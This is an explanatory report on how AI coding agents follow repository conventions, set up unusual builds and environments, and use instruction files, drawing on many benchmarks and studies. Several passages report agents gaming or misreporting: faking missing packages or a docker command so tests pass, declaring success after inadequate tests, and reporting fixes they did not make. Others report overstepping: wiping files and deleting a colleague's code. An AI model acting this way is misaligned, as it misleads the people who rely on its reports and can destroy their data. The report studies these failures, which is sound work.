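The main experiment used a small web server for managing tasks and projects. Each endpoint, the code that handles one kind of request, had its own file. Three endpoints dealt with tasks and three with projects, and the agent had to add another for tasks. Hidden tests accepted either of two ways to write it, and a separate program identified which one the agent had used. The study covered six such choices:

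- a task's identifier as a number or as text
- `project_id` or `projectId`
- `completed` or `is_completed`
- the response on its own or inside a `data` wrapper
- a "not found" response written on the spot, or an error raised for a central handler
- a dictionary lookup or a chain of `if` statements

The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. They made 5,625 attempts, including those in follow-up tests.

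When the researchers removed all six endpoints, the agents all preferred the same option for each choice and used it in 359 of 360 attempts overall. When all six endpoints used the opposite option, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 attempts. For instance, they never used the `data` wrapper when there were no endpoints, but always used it when all six endpoints did.

The results were less clear when the existing code was inconsistent. The researchers called one option in each pair the alternative and varied how many files used it.

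| Files using the alternative | New endpoints that used it (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One of the three task files | 21 |
| Two of the three task files | 49 |
| All three task files | 96 |
| All three project files, no task files | 4 |
| All six files | over 99 |

When the task files and project files disagreed, the agents followed the task files and largely ignored the project files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced a conflict over identifiers in 45 attempts. It had the project files in its context every time and explicitly discussed the difference in 22 of those attempts, but it still followed the task files.

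The file an example appeared in sometimes mattered more than the number of examples. When two of the three task files used text identifiers, GPT-6 Sol adopted them in all 15 attempts or in none, depending on which two files used them. Sonnet used `projectId` in 11 of 15 attempts when it appeared only in the file that lists tasks, but never when it appeared in both of the other task files. The listing endpoint may be the closest example for an endpoint that retrieves a task, but the study did not establish why that file had so much influence. The placement effect did not appear in one of the four combinations of choice and agent tested.

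The researchers repeated the comparison in four open-source servers written in Python, Go and TypeScript. All 945 working solutions that the program could classify handled errors the same way as the neighbouring code. Agents matched the neighbouring code on whether to use the `data` wrapper in 85 per cent of working solutions. When the neighbouring code used the wrapper, only 70 per cent of working solutions did too, and Sonnet never used it in 30 attempts on the Go server.

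### When a written decision overrides the code

Copying existing code is a mistake when the project's maintainers have decided to change it. The study tested this by making all six endpoints use one option and giving the agent a written rule that required the other. The rule stated that it took priority over existing code.

| Guidance | Attempts that worked and used the required option |
|---|---|
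| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example only | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule only | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

A code example was unreliable because it didn't indicate which code the agent should imitate. Sonnet didn't follow an example with text identifiers in any of 15 attempts, although it had readily copied the same pattern from existing files. The rule worked equally well in the task description and in an instruction file that the harness loaded automatically, succeeding in all 60 attempts in each place. In the open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120 attempts.

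This test was very favourable to written guidance because the rule was one or two sentences about the exact line the agent was about to write, whereas SWE-CC's files could contain over a hundred rules. Some teams keep full decision records, which include the reasons for a choice and the options they rejected. *Precedent or Intent?* recommends recording the reasons, but its experiments tested only the rule and its priority.

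### Do agents ignore local patterns?

Agents do not generally ignore local patterns. Four agents abandoned their shared preferences almost every time the existing code consistently did something else. If all the functions in Tidewell's invoice module return result objects, an agent adding another function will probably make it return one too, so the `ValueError` in the earlier example is less likely there than it might seem.

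However, the experiment made conventions easy to follow. The task told agents to follow the existing code's conventions, without mentioning the choice being tested. The repository was small, and the files with the pattern did almost the same job as the new one. Both options were common, and neither looked like a mistake. If an agent always picks the likelier option, even a weak preference will produce the same choice every time, so the 359 matching choices don't imply a strong default.

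Karpathy's nanochat was a harder case, because the missing DDP container looked like a bug. In the odds model, the prior odds against the local answer were higher and the local cue was weaker. SWE-CC also differs, because source files don't show which tests to run before committing or that a commit message needs an issue number. The studies are therefore reasonably consistent with each other, although no experiment has varied both the strength of the default and the visibility of the pattern in the same repository.

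Copying the nearest code can break a convention. Suppose a team has moved its project endpoints to central error handling and plans to move the task endpoints next. An agent that adds a task endpoint will probably use the old style. In the experiment most like this, agents used the central handler in only 6 of 60 attempts, even though all three project files used it. This makes a half-finished migration risky, since each new file in the old style gives the next agent another example to copy.

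It is also unclear whether agents follow a repository's conventions when they start a new module. The experiments included either existing files for the same resource or no endpoints at all, so they did not test what an agent does when related modules are the only examples.

### How small error rates add up

As with programs that make many library calls, an agent can have a high success rate on each rule and still make few changes that follow them all. An agent that follows each of 20 independent conventions 95 per cent of the time will follow all 20 in only 36 per cent of its changes (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To follow all 20 in half of its changes, it would need to follow each one 96.6 per cent of the time, and to follow them all in nine out of ten changes, 99.5 per cent. Twenty is a realistic number, since an average of 22.6 rules applied to each SWE-CC run.

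In practice, violations aren't independent. An agent that never opens the contributor guide may break five rules at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer changes. Suppose a repository has 20 rules and an agent's average compliance rate is 95 per cent. The agent could follow every rule in 95 per cent of changes and none in the rest, or it could break exactly one rule in every change, so that no change complies fully. Reviewers therefore can't work out from an average compliance rate how many changes they would have to send back.

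How much trouble a violation causes also depends on which convention the agent breaks. A formatting tool can fix inconsistent spacing automatically, and a maintainer can edit a commit message in seconds, but a duplicated rounding function may go unnoticed until somebody changes the original.

### What maintainers accept

Maintainers' decisions show how much such faults matter. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers to review 296 agent-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. All the agent-written changes in the main analysis had passed SWE-bench's tests.

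The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, which raised a rate of 34 per cent to 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate across all tasks was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

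This is strong evidence that tests overstate how much of an agent's work is ready to merge, but it doesn't show how often agents broke conventions. Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection, but the "code quality" option covered both verbose code and failure to follow the repository's standards, and METR did not count these separately. Other rejected changes passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

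The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. This variation may reflect how strict or unusual each project's standards are, but it may also reflect differences between reviewers, since Sphinx and pytest had only one each.

The review conditions could bias the result in either direction. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the agents, but the agents couldn't respond to feedback, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and repository standards. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better.

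### Conventions that nobody wrote down

A maintainer can reject a change for breaking an unwritten rule, which an agent has no straightforward way to learn. The best-known evidence comes from an earlier METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It studied 16 developers working on large, mature projects that they had known for five years on average. For each of 246 real tasks, the trial randomly allowed or forbade AI tools, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

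The developers often said that the AI lacked their undocumented knowledge of the code. One compared it to a new contributor and complained that it chose the wrong places to edit. Another described a line that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The developers knew what data would reach that line, but this knowledge was "very hard to give as [context to the model]".

Becker and colleagues hypothesised from such remarks that developers rely more on unwritten knowledge in large, mature repositories, which makes it harder for AI to help them. The trial did not measure how much of the delay came from this. Doing so would have required varying the knowledge available to the AI, for instance by having a developer write it down for half of the tasks.

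A follow-up that began in August 2025 did not reproduce the slowdown. METR (2026) found that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial and 4 per cent less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably makes the benefit look too small. It believes AI speeds developers up more now than in early 2025. The follow-up provides no evidence on whether newer agents handle unwritten knowledge better.

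### A company's own components

Evidence from private code would be more directly relevant, but the main study comes from DesignVerse, a Bucharest startup that sells a solution to the problem. It published its *AI Coding Drift Report* in November 2026. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's tests on 15 private codebases in sectors such as banking, aviation and defence. Each was 15 to 20 years old and had more than a million lines, and most were in Ada, C++ or COBOL.

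DesignVerse tested two widely used coding agents, which it didn't name. Both had access to the entire repository but no custom rules or extra company information. An agent failed a task if it invented an interface or library, or used a public component when an internal one existed. The agents used the organisation's own components where appropriate 55 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for DesignVerse's own product.

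The figure of 55 to 59 per cent is at least plausible and fits the pattern of closest-match errors. However, it combines two faults with different effects, since an invented interface will usually fail when the code runs, while a public substitute may work. The comparison with 92 per cent shows little about the value of context because the product also ran on a different model, as DesignVerse's chief executive acknowledged to Constantin. The company has an interest in reporting a large gap, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the code is private and the agents are unnamed.

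### Differences between repositories

If conventions make some projects harder for agents, the outcomes of agents' pull requests should vary between projects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that they do, and by more than the outcomes of people's pull requests. Besides the difference in resolution time described earlier, the variance in rejection between repositories was 2.39 times as large for agents as for people. The paper did not detect a difference for the number of review rounds or comments.

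Strong local conventions could produce this pattern, because an agent would do well where its defaults fit them and badly elsewhere. But the study did not measure whether any pull request followed a convention, and it lists several other explanations. Some repositories may apply special review rules to agents without publishing them. Only 7 of 316 repositories had a published policy on agent contributions in force, too few to test its effect. Developers may also run agents in projects they control and merge the results themselves. Most repositories had pull requests from only one agent product, so differences between repositories may partly be differences between agents.

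Some of the difference may exist before code review. Pull request size is fixed before review begins, and it also varied more between repositories for agents than for people.

Acceptance is also weak evidence that an agent followed a repository's conventions. In the wider dataset, 58 per cent of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening, and many had no recorded review or comment, so code that duplicated a helper or bypassed a layer could easily have been accepted. The data end in July 2025 and cover only public projects with more than 100 stars, whose maintainers may enforce conventions quite differently from a company team.

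## What goes wrong when the build, configuration or infrastructure is unusual?

A wrong guess about the build or the infrastructure often causes an error, unlike a broken convention. The error message can help the agent find the problem, but it can also mislead the agent by describing a symptom several steps away from the cause.

### One task in Tidewell

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a rounding error on Tidewell's invoices. The agent finds and corrects the faulty line within minutes, but has trouble testing the change.

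A coding agent runs `pip install -r requirements.txt`, the usual way to install a Python project's packages, but the command fails because the machine has no internet access. The README gives the address of the internal mirror, but the agent doesn't open it. Most of the packages are already on the machine, and the agent writes a ten-line substitute for the missing one, `gatepost`, so that the code will at least load.

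Next, the agent runs `pytest`. Forty tests fail because they need a database on port 5544, which the `./check` script would have started. PostgreSQL normally uses port 5432, so the agent decides that 5544 is a typo and changes it to 5432 in `tidewell.tbl`. Another program's PostgreSQL database happens to be running on that port. The tests connect to it, create their tables there and pass.

The agent reports that it has fixed a rounding error and a configuration problem, but it has fixed only the rounding error. The next developer who runs `./check` gets forty failures, because the script still starts its database on port 5544, while the settings now specify 5432.

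| Step | Wrong assumption | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | They come from the public index | The README, which gives the mirror's address |
| Running the tests | `pytest` needs no preparation | The contents of `./check` |
| Reading the failure | The database address is wrong | A search for "5544", which leads to `./check` |
| Editing the settings | An unusual port is a mistake | The file's history, with the same port through two years of passing builds |
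| Reporting success | Passing tests mean a working project | A run of `./check` on a fresh copy |

Most of these checks take seconds. The agent skipped them because each assumption would have been correct in most Python projects.

### The wrong test command in practice

*Keystone-Eval* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes a real example of the second mistake. Imbue was testing its own tool, in which an agent prepares a container for a project and writes one script to run all the project's tests. To check whether the script tested the source code, Imbue made up to 20 broken versions of each project and ran the script on them.

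NumPy has its own test command, `spin test`. Claude Opus 4.6's script used generic pip and pytest commands instead. Almost 49,000 tests passed, but the script missed the deliberately introduced faults. Part of NumPy needs compiling, so the script kept testing the version the agent had compiled earlier. GPT-5.4 used `spin test`, which recompiles the code first, and caught all 20 faults.

In Imbue's tests on nearly 200 codebases, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working container and a passing test script 93 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.4. On a stricter measure, Opus succeeded 58 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 75 per cent. The stricter measure required the script to pass on the original code, catch as many faults as any model's script had caught, and pass again once the code was restored. Imbue did not count how many of the failures came from generic commands. In other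 projects, agents avoided compiling the code because it was slow or difficult, which is a different problem from not knowing the local command.

### How often set-up succeeds

Several benchmarks test only whether an agent can get a project running. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin et al., 2025) tests agents on writing installation scripts for 994 public projects, excluding any that a fixed, general-purpose script could already set up. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) starts agents in a bare Linux system and covers databases and background services as well as the usual packages. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu et al., 2026) later used 54 of SetupBench's tasks to test a new harness.

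*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest of these benchmarks. Its 51 tasks use software that researchers released with their papers. In each task, the agent had to set up a new virtual machine so that a short version of an experiment from the paper would run.

| Tasks | Test of success | Agent | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvBench, 329 Python projects | No missing packages, judging by the code alone | Simple agent with GPT-4o | 6.7 |
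| EnvBench, 665 Java and Kotlin projects | The project compiles | Simple agent with GPT-4o | 29.5 |
| SetupBench, repositories | A prepared command succeeds | OpenHands, various models | 38.9–57.4 |
| SetupBench, local databases | A prepared command succeeds | OpenHands, various models | 20.0–53.3 |
| SetupBench, repositories, 2026 | A prepared command succeeds | HerAgent with GPT-5.4 | 68.5–75.9 |
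| DeployBench, research software | The experiment runs and gives the expected output | OpenHands, five models | 7.8–51.0 |

The range for HerAgent covers three separate attempts at the whole set. Li and colleagues report a higher headline figure, 90.7 per cent, because they count a task as solved if any of the three attempts worked. The same rule raises HerAgent's score in their comparison of harnesses. With GPT-4.1, HerAgent scored 70.4 per cent and OpenHands 46.3 per cent, but HerAgent averaged only 58.6 per cent on a single attempt. If the OpenHands score comes from single attempts, HerAgent's improvement over it was about 12 percentage points rather than 24.

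A benchmark's results depend just as much on how it checks success. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a result from *SetupX* (2026), which tested agents on 100 of EnvBench's Python projects. About 90 per cent of the projects passed a check that only reads the code for missing packages, but only 38 per cent passed when a program tried to load the packages. EnvBench used the more lenient kind of check for Python, and its best agent still scored under 7 per cent. Some of those projects may have been impossible to set up. On a sample of 30, scripts written by experts succeeded for 66.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best agent.

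These scores don't measure the effect of unusual tools, because most of the projects use common ones. EnvBench kept only projects that use a single standard package manager or build tool, such as pip or Maven. None of the benchmarks compares a standard build with a non-standard build of the same project. Much of the difficulty could come from version conflicts and poor instructions, which also affect projects that use popular tools.

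DeployBench offers indirect evidence. Averaged over the five models, agents succeeded on 20 per cent of the tasks with software from before 2020 and 31 per cent of those with newer software. Old software often needs repairs before it will run on a current system. SILT, a data-storage system from 2011, relied on parts of a library that no longer exist. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line adapter and changed eight other files to make it work. On the five tasks that involved building a Linux kernel, an unusual job for an application developer, agents succeeded in 6 of 25 runs, or 24 per cent. The average for all tasks was 29 per cent, but with only 25 kernel runs the difference may be chance.

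### Common failures

Arora and colleagues found three recurring failures by agents on SetupBench. The agents left out development tools such as test runners, invented requirements, and made changes that did not persist. For example, a program may work in the terminal session where the agent set a variable but fail when the developer opens a new one. The researchers also judged 38 to 89 per cent of the agents' actions unnecessary compared with the most efficient human approach.

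In DeployBench, the main causes of failure included incompatible package versions, missing graphics drivers, failed compilation and files in the wrong place. Tasks that every model failed had 3.5 of these causes on average, compared with 2.6 for tasks that some models solved. *HerAgent* (2026) notes that developers widely regard C and C++ projects as the hardest to set up, because they use many different build systems and have strict compiler requirements.

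An agent can also get stuck when a command fails because of an earlier one. Li and colleagues give an example from DataHub, a large project with parts in three languages. The agent installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript programs, without error. Seven commands later, the web interface failed because that version had dropped an old hashing method that the project's build needed. An agent that undoes only its last command will leave the wrong version of Node in place and keep trying to fix the later error.

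HerAgent divides the set-up into stages, such as system packages and test tools. It checks each stage, saves a copy of the environment, and can return to an earlier copy if it traces the problem there. Li and colleagues removed parts of this design while keeping the same model, GPT-5.4:

| Version of HerAgent | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 90.7 |
| Undoes single commands after a failure | 53.7 |
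| Rewrites the whole set-up script after a failure | 46.3 |
| Repairs the environment but doesn't save the repairs in the script | 25.9 |

The version in the last row often got the environment working, then failed because a fresh copy built from its script lacked the repairs. The Tidewell agent would have the same problem if it started a database by hand without recording that step.

After an error in DeployBench, agents read the logs or changed the command 53 per cent of the time in successful runs and 36 per cent of the time in failed runs. In failed runs, they more often waited or tried the same thing again. Careful diagnosis may have caused the successes, but harder tasks would also produce more repetition and more failure.

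### Stopping too soon

In 102 of the 181 failed runs that Wang and colleagues recorded, the agent decided to stop before it ran out of time or steps. It reported complete success in 60 of those 102 runs and partial success in 32.

Most of these agents had run a test, but it didn't check what the task required. In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It tested the method's own small library on a toy model, and when that worked, it declared success. But it had never installed several other packages that the paper's experiment needed. In all 12 failed runs that GPT-5.3-Codex ended itself, it had run a real but inadequate test.

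The benchmark's instructions may have encouraged it. They told the agent to run "a simple test" but not how the result would be scored, so the agent had to work out from the paper what the environment was for. A developer creates the same uncertainty by saying "get this running" without saying what should run. In Tidewell, naming `./check` in the request would remove that uncertainty.

Agents also fail to follow requirements that are stated explicitly. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 20 problems, mostly in C++, that required a complete project with its own build configuration. Some agents committed their code locally but never pushed it to the server, so the submission was incomplete. Others gave the finished program the wrong name, submitted temporary build files, or edited templates they were told not to touch.

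Lu and colleagues conclude that agents treat such requirements as secondary to working code. They don't report how often each error occurred, so these errors could be rare. Only 4.5 per cent of submissions failed to compile, compared with 42 per cent that gave wrong answers, so build problems were a small part of the total. However, failing to push a commit wastes all the work on a task.

### When the environment changes during the task

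An agent that has read every relevant file can still misunderstand its environment if somebody changes it while the agent works. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such changes. They let an agent start a task, saved its history and workspace, and ran it twice from that point, once as normal and once with a relevant change, such as a colleague's edit or a new way to call a tool. They used 120 scenarios, with nine possible moments for each change.

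All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, succeeded in 67 per cent of unchanged continuations and 25 per cent of changed ones. It succeeded in the changed version of only 30 per cent of the continuations it completed unchanged. No system succeeded in both versions of any scenario where a tool or its login procedure changed, or where information the agent had gathered earlier went out of date.

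Tests could still pass after an agent deleted someone else's work. In a Django task, a colleague added a function while the agent was working. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests passed.

Scoring accounts for part of the drop. A changed continuation had to pass additional checks, so it was harder as well as surprising. In a scikit-learn task, the original tests passed, but the agent failed partly because it had not consulted an information source again after its last edit. Huang and colleagues confirmed that every scenario had at least one valid solution, but a competent developer might still not have thought to take each required step. That possibility matters more because all 17 systems scored zero.

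One follow-up test suggests that old information misleads agents. The researchers told five systems about the change, let them reread the current state and removed the earlier conversation. Together, these steps raised paired success by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11 and 18 per cent. Removing the earlier conversation helped most in four of the five systems. A larger token budget helped at first, but going beyond four times the normal amount made almost no difference.

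### Operating systems and harnesses

The set-up experiments in EnvBench, SetupBench, HerAgent and DeployBench all ran on Linux, so they provide no evidence about Windows, which uses different file paths and many different everyday commands. If Tidewell's `./check` is a Unix shell script, it won't run in a standard Windows terminal. OpenAI said in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model it had trained to operate in Windows environments. That suggests a gap in the training of its earlier models but doesn't show how badly they performed.

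The harness is another part of the environment that may be unfamiliar. In OpenHands, an agent can set how long the command tool waits for a result. GPT-5.3-Codex set this limit on every command in DeployBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro set it on only 2 per cent. As a result, Gemini often got control back before a long installation had finished and needed more turns to wait for it. Wang and colleagues don't claim that setting the limit would have raised Gemini's score.

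ProjDevBench ran two models in the same five harnesses. The scores, out of 100, combine test results with a review of the code.

| Harness | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 77.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 57.3 | 68.9 |
| Cursor | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Augment | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| GitHub Copilot | 61.7 | 67.2 |

Each model did much better in its own developer's harness than in the competing developer's. This could be because the tools were familiar, since developers train some models in particular harnesses. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better in Cursor and Augment than in Claude Code, so the developer's own harness isn't always the best one for a model. The harnesses also differ in more than their tools, and each combination of model and harness was run only once on each of the 20 problems. A test that isolates the effect of unfamiliar tool formats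 would keep one harness and change only the names of its tools and how the model calls them.

The memory available to an agent's programs can affect the agent's score. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different resource limits. Success rates rose as the limits became looser, mainly because fewer programs crashed for lack of resources. A company whose test machines have limited resources could mistake these crashes for a weakness in the agent.

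### A storage service that was almost compatible

Closest-match errors can involve infrastructure as well as libraries. A developer with more than 15 years' experience described one in his own product. The product stored copies of virtual machines through the standard client library for S3, Amazon's storage service. He had switched to Cloudflare's storage by changing only the address and access keys. He then wanted to support Google's storage, which also offers an S3-compatible interface, and expected the same small change to work.

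Amazon's current client library could not log in to Google's version of the service. Google also uses different names for the fields that carry a customer's own encryption key, and the library has no option to rename them. Claude Code tried an older version of the library without asking, and after about half an hour concluded that the task was impossible. The developer then asked for a client built specifically for Google's service. Claude Code failed again, this time on the signature that each request needs, and Codex CLI got stuck at the same point.

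The next day, he asked Claude Code for a simpler client without customer encryption keys, and it quickly wrote one that worked. He then asked it to add the keys, which took only a few small changes, so the original task had been possible.

The task was well defined and had thorough tests, so vague instructions don't explain the failure. The developer made the first wrong assumption, and the agent discovered the incompatibility by running those tests. The agent's more serious mistake was treating its failure as proof that Google's service lacked the feature. Splitting the work into two steps may explain the different result, but so may luck, since the developer didn't repeat either approach.

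### When a wrong assumption damages something

A wrong assumption may waste only an afternoon, but it can destroy data if the agent acts on it with an irreversible command. In Tidewell, the agent changed the port number, which connected the tests to another program's database. If the tests start by emptying a table called `accounts`, and that database has a table with the same name, the other program loses the data in it.

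Three things had to go wrong for that to be a lasting loss: the agent assumed that the database on port 5432 was Tidewell's, its account had permission to delete another program's data, and nobody had a recent backup. Only the first is a mistake about an unfamiliar environment. Tighter permissions would have stopped the deletion and a recent backup would have made it a minor problem, but neither would have corrected the agent's assumption about the port.

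In July 2025, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, reported losing files after asking it to reorganise a folder. By his reconstruction, the agent's command to create a new folder failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed, and each file it tried to move there overwrote the previous one. A backup would have saved the files, but the agent would still have been wrong about the folder. It could have found the error by listing the parent folder's contents before moving anything.

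Accounts of this kind show that such losses can happen, but not how often, because people publish the disasters and not the uneventful sessions. The person reporting the loss also has to reconstruct what the agent assumed, often from the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong.

### Incompetence or a failure to ask?

An agent that destroys data may not have detected a problem, or it may have detected one and carried on. The agent that tested NumPy with pytest seems not to have detected a problem. It saw almost 49,000 passing tests, so it had no reason to ask a question.

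Other agents recognised the obstacle. In one of Imbue's projects, three tests needed Docker, a program for running containers, but it was unavailable and the agents could not ask anybody what to do. GPT-5.4 wrote a fake `docker` command that ran the test code directly, so the tests misleadingly passed without testing what they were meant to. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the three tests off and left a comment explaining why.

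None of these studies counts how often agents ask a question before acting, and in most of them there was nobody to ask. Matter's student project at Uppsala University comes closest, because it measured whether agents report a problem they cannot solve. He built small repositories that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, such as one on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake version of the package or changed the tests.

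| Condition | Runs in which the agent faked the package |
|---|---|
| SetupX, no rule against it | 16 of 16 |
| SetupX, a rule in the prompt | 15 of 24 |
| Matter's own harness, a rule and a clear way to stop and report | 0 of 16 |

In the first two rows, the model was Qwen3.5 Plus. The rule prohibited writing a replacement for a missing package and required the agent to report that the environment could not be configured. Most runs broke this rule. Of the nine that obeyed it, five ended with such a report and four ran out of steps.

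The third row shows no faking, but with only 16 runs the true rate could be as high as 17 per cent. The harness had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new option. When Matter added a reporting tool to an existing harness called Repo2Run, the tool worked only after he also replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests. This suggests that agents carry on instead of reporting a problem partly because their prompts emphasise passing tests. If so, whether they report it depends as much on the harness as on the model.

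Developers see the same behaviour in ordinary work. The developer with the storage problem had also asked Claude Code to stop authors on his site from having the same name. Existing records had empty names, which would have broken the database change. The agent left out the uniqueness rule, skipped its tests and reported success, when it could have resolved the problem by asking him about the old records.

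Asking about everything would make an agent useless, though. Let p be the probability that an assumption is wrong, L the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting someone. Asking is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

Suppose that stopping to ask the user a question takes five minutes. If `pytest` is the wrong command 90 per cent of the time but a failed run wastes only half a minute, the expected loss is 27 seconds, so the agent should try it without asking. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a database belongs to somebody else and rebuilding it would take 80 hours, the expected loss is 48 minutes, so the agent should ask before emptying it.

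The agent has to estimate p itself, and its estimate is least reliable in an unusual environment. The Tidewell agent was sure that 5544 was a typo, so it would not have asked, no matter how easy the harness made it to ask, unless it had been required to get confirmation for any change to another program's data.

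## Does written guidance correct the defaults?

The agent would have avoided most of its mistakes in Tidewell if it had been told that the tests run through `./check` and that packages come from the internal mirror. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md would have given it both facts, because the harness automatically loads the file into the agent's context.

In recent experiments, instruction files changed how agents worked but made little measurable difference to how many tasks they solved. Agents usually followed a file even when it was out of date.

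### How guidance reaches the model

Guidance can reach the model by several routes, which use its limited context differently.

| Type of guidance | How it reaches the model | What it costs in context |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The harness inserts it before the task | Its full length on every turn, relevant or not |
| Retrieved documentation | The agent searches for it or queries a documentation server | The length of each result, including any menus and links on a web page |
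| Example code | The agent opens a file that uses the library or convention | The length of the file |
| Error message | A command fails and the harness returns its output | Usually a few lines, and only after a mistake |

Retrieved text normally stays in the context for later turns, so retrieval saves space only if the agent fetches less than a full reference. The agent also has to realise it needs to look something up. In SWE-CC, agents with a link to the contributor rules rarely retrieved them.

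Microsoft recommends a short instruction file that explains what a technology is and a server that returns exact function signatures on request. A full reference in the instruction file could use thousands of tokens on every turn, even in tasks that don't use the library.

Xu and Wu (2026) explain in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that the routes also differ in authority. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message near the start of the context, with a preamble that ends "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI does much the same with AGENTS.md, but without the emphatic preamble. Existing code and error messages arrive as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent.

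### Correcting and teaching

If a model can already use a technology but defaults to an old version, a short correction such as "Use version 3 of this library, not version 2" may be enough. The web framework Next.js now adds a note to AGENTS.md that the framework's interfaces and conventions "may all differ from your training data", along with the location of the current documentation.

A sentence that corrects a default is useless for a private library, because the model doesn't know what the library does. Microsoft suggests that correcting a few defaults might take 500 tokens and introducing a private library 3,000, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. The guidance only needs to cover how the library differs from the public technology it is built on.

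Microsoft recommends teaching an unfamiliar technology in a particular order. Its example is Contoso Identity, the fictional authentication library that an agent mistakes for OAuth:

1. What it is and what problem it solves. Contoso Identity authenticates internal services to each other with certificates, and it isn't OAuth.
2. The three to five concepts a developer needs first, such as what a session is and how long it lasts.
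3. The general shape of the interface, such as starting a session with `SessionManager.create(config)`.
4. Common tasks, with annotated code.
5. Edge cases and steps that people often forget.

Microsoft says most teams start their written guidance with edge cases because those cause the mistakes the teams notice. An agent told only to call `dispose()` on a session may add that call to code that never started a session.

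The opening lines for Tidewell's `gatepost` could be: "`gatepost` attaches a signed, single-use ticket to each request. It isn't OAuth. Never store or renew a ticket." Microsoft doesn't report testing the order it recommends. The private-library experiments support one part of it, since worked examples helped most when a task needed many functions.

### Error messages as guidance

Whoever writes an instruction file has to anticipate a mistake, whereas an error message appears when the agent makes it. Suppose an agent passes OAuth settings to Contoso Identity. If the error is only "Invalid configuration", the agent may try one variation after another. Microsoft proposes a message that lists the required fields, notes that the settings look like OAuth, and gives the path to the right document.

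`gatepost` could respond to a reused ticket with "Each ticket works for one request. Create a new one." Next.js, a public framework, takes the same approach in version 16.3. Some of its error messages include labelled fixes, and each rule has documentation written for agents.

Better error messages help only with mistakes that cause an error, so they would do little to help agents follow conventions such as Tidewell's result objects. Microsoft suggests that a specific message lets an agent correct itself in one turn instead of ten, but again gives no measurements.

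### Instruction files and task success

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of instruction files. It used 138 new tasks built from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had committed instruction files. Four agents attempted each task once under each of three conditions: with no instruction file, with one that a model had written using the harness's recommended command, and with the developers' own file. The agents also attempted 300 older tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench whose repositories had no developer-written instruction files. They attempted these tasks with and without model-written files.

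The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model and harness | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, model-written | New tasks, no file | New tasks, model-written | New tasks, developer-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini, Codex | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
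| Qwen3-30B-Coder, Qwen Code | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Model-written files lowered the average by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). Developer-written files outperformed model-written ones by 4.2 points (p = 0.038), but that difference would not remain significant after the usual correction for four comparisons.

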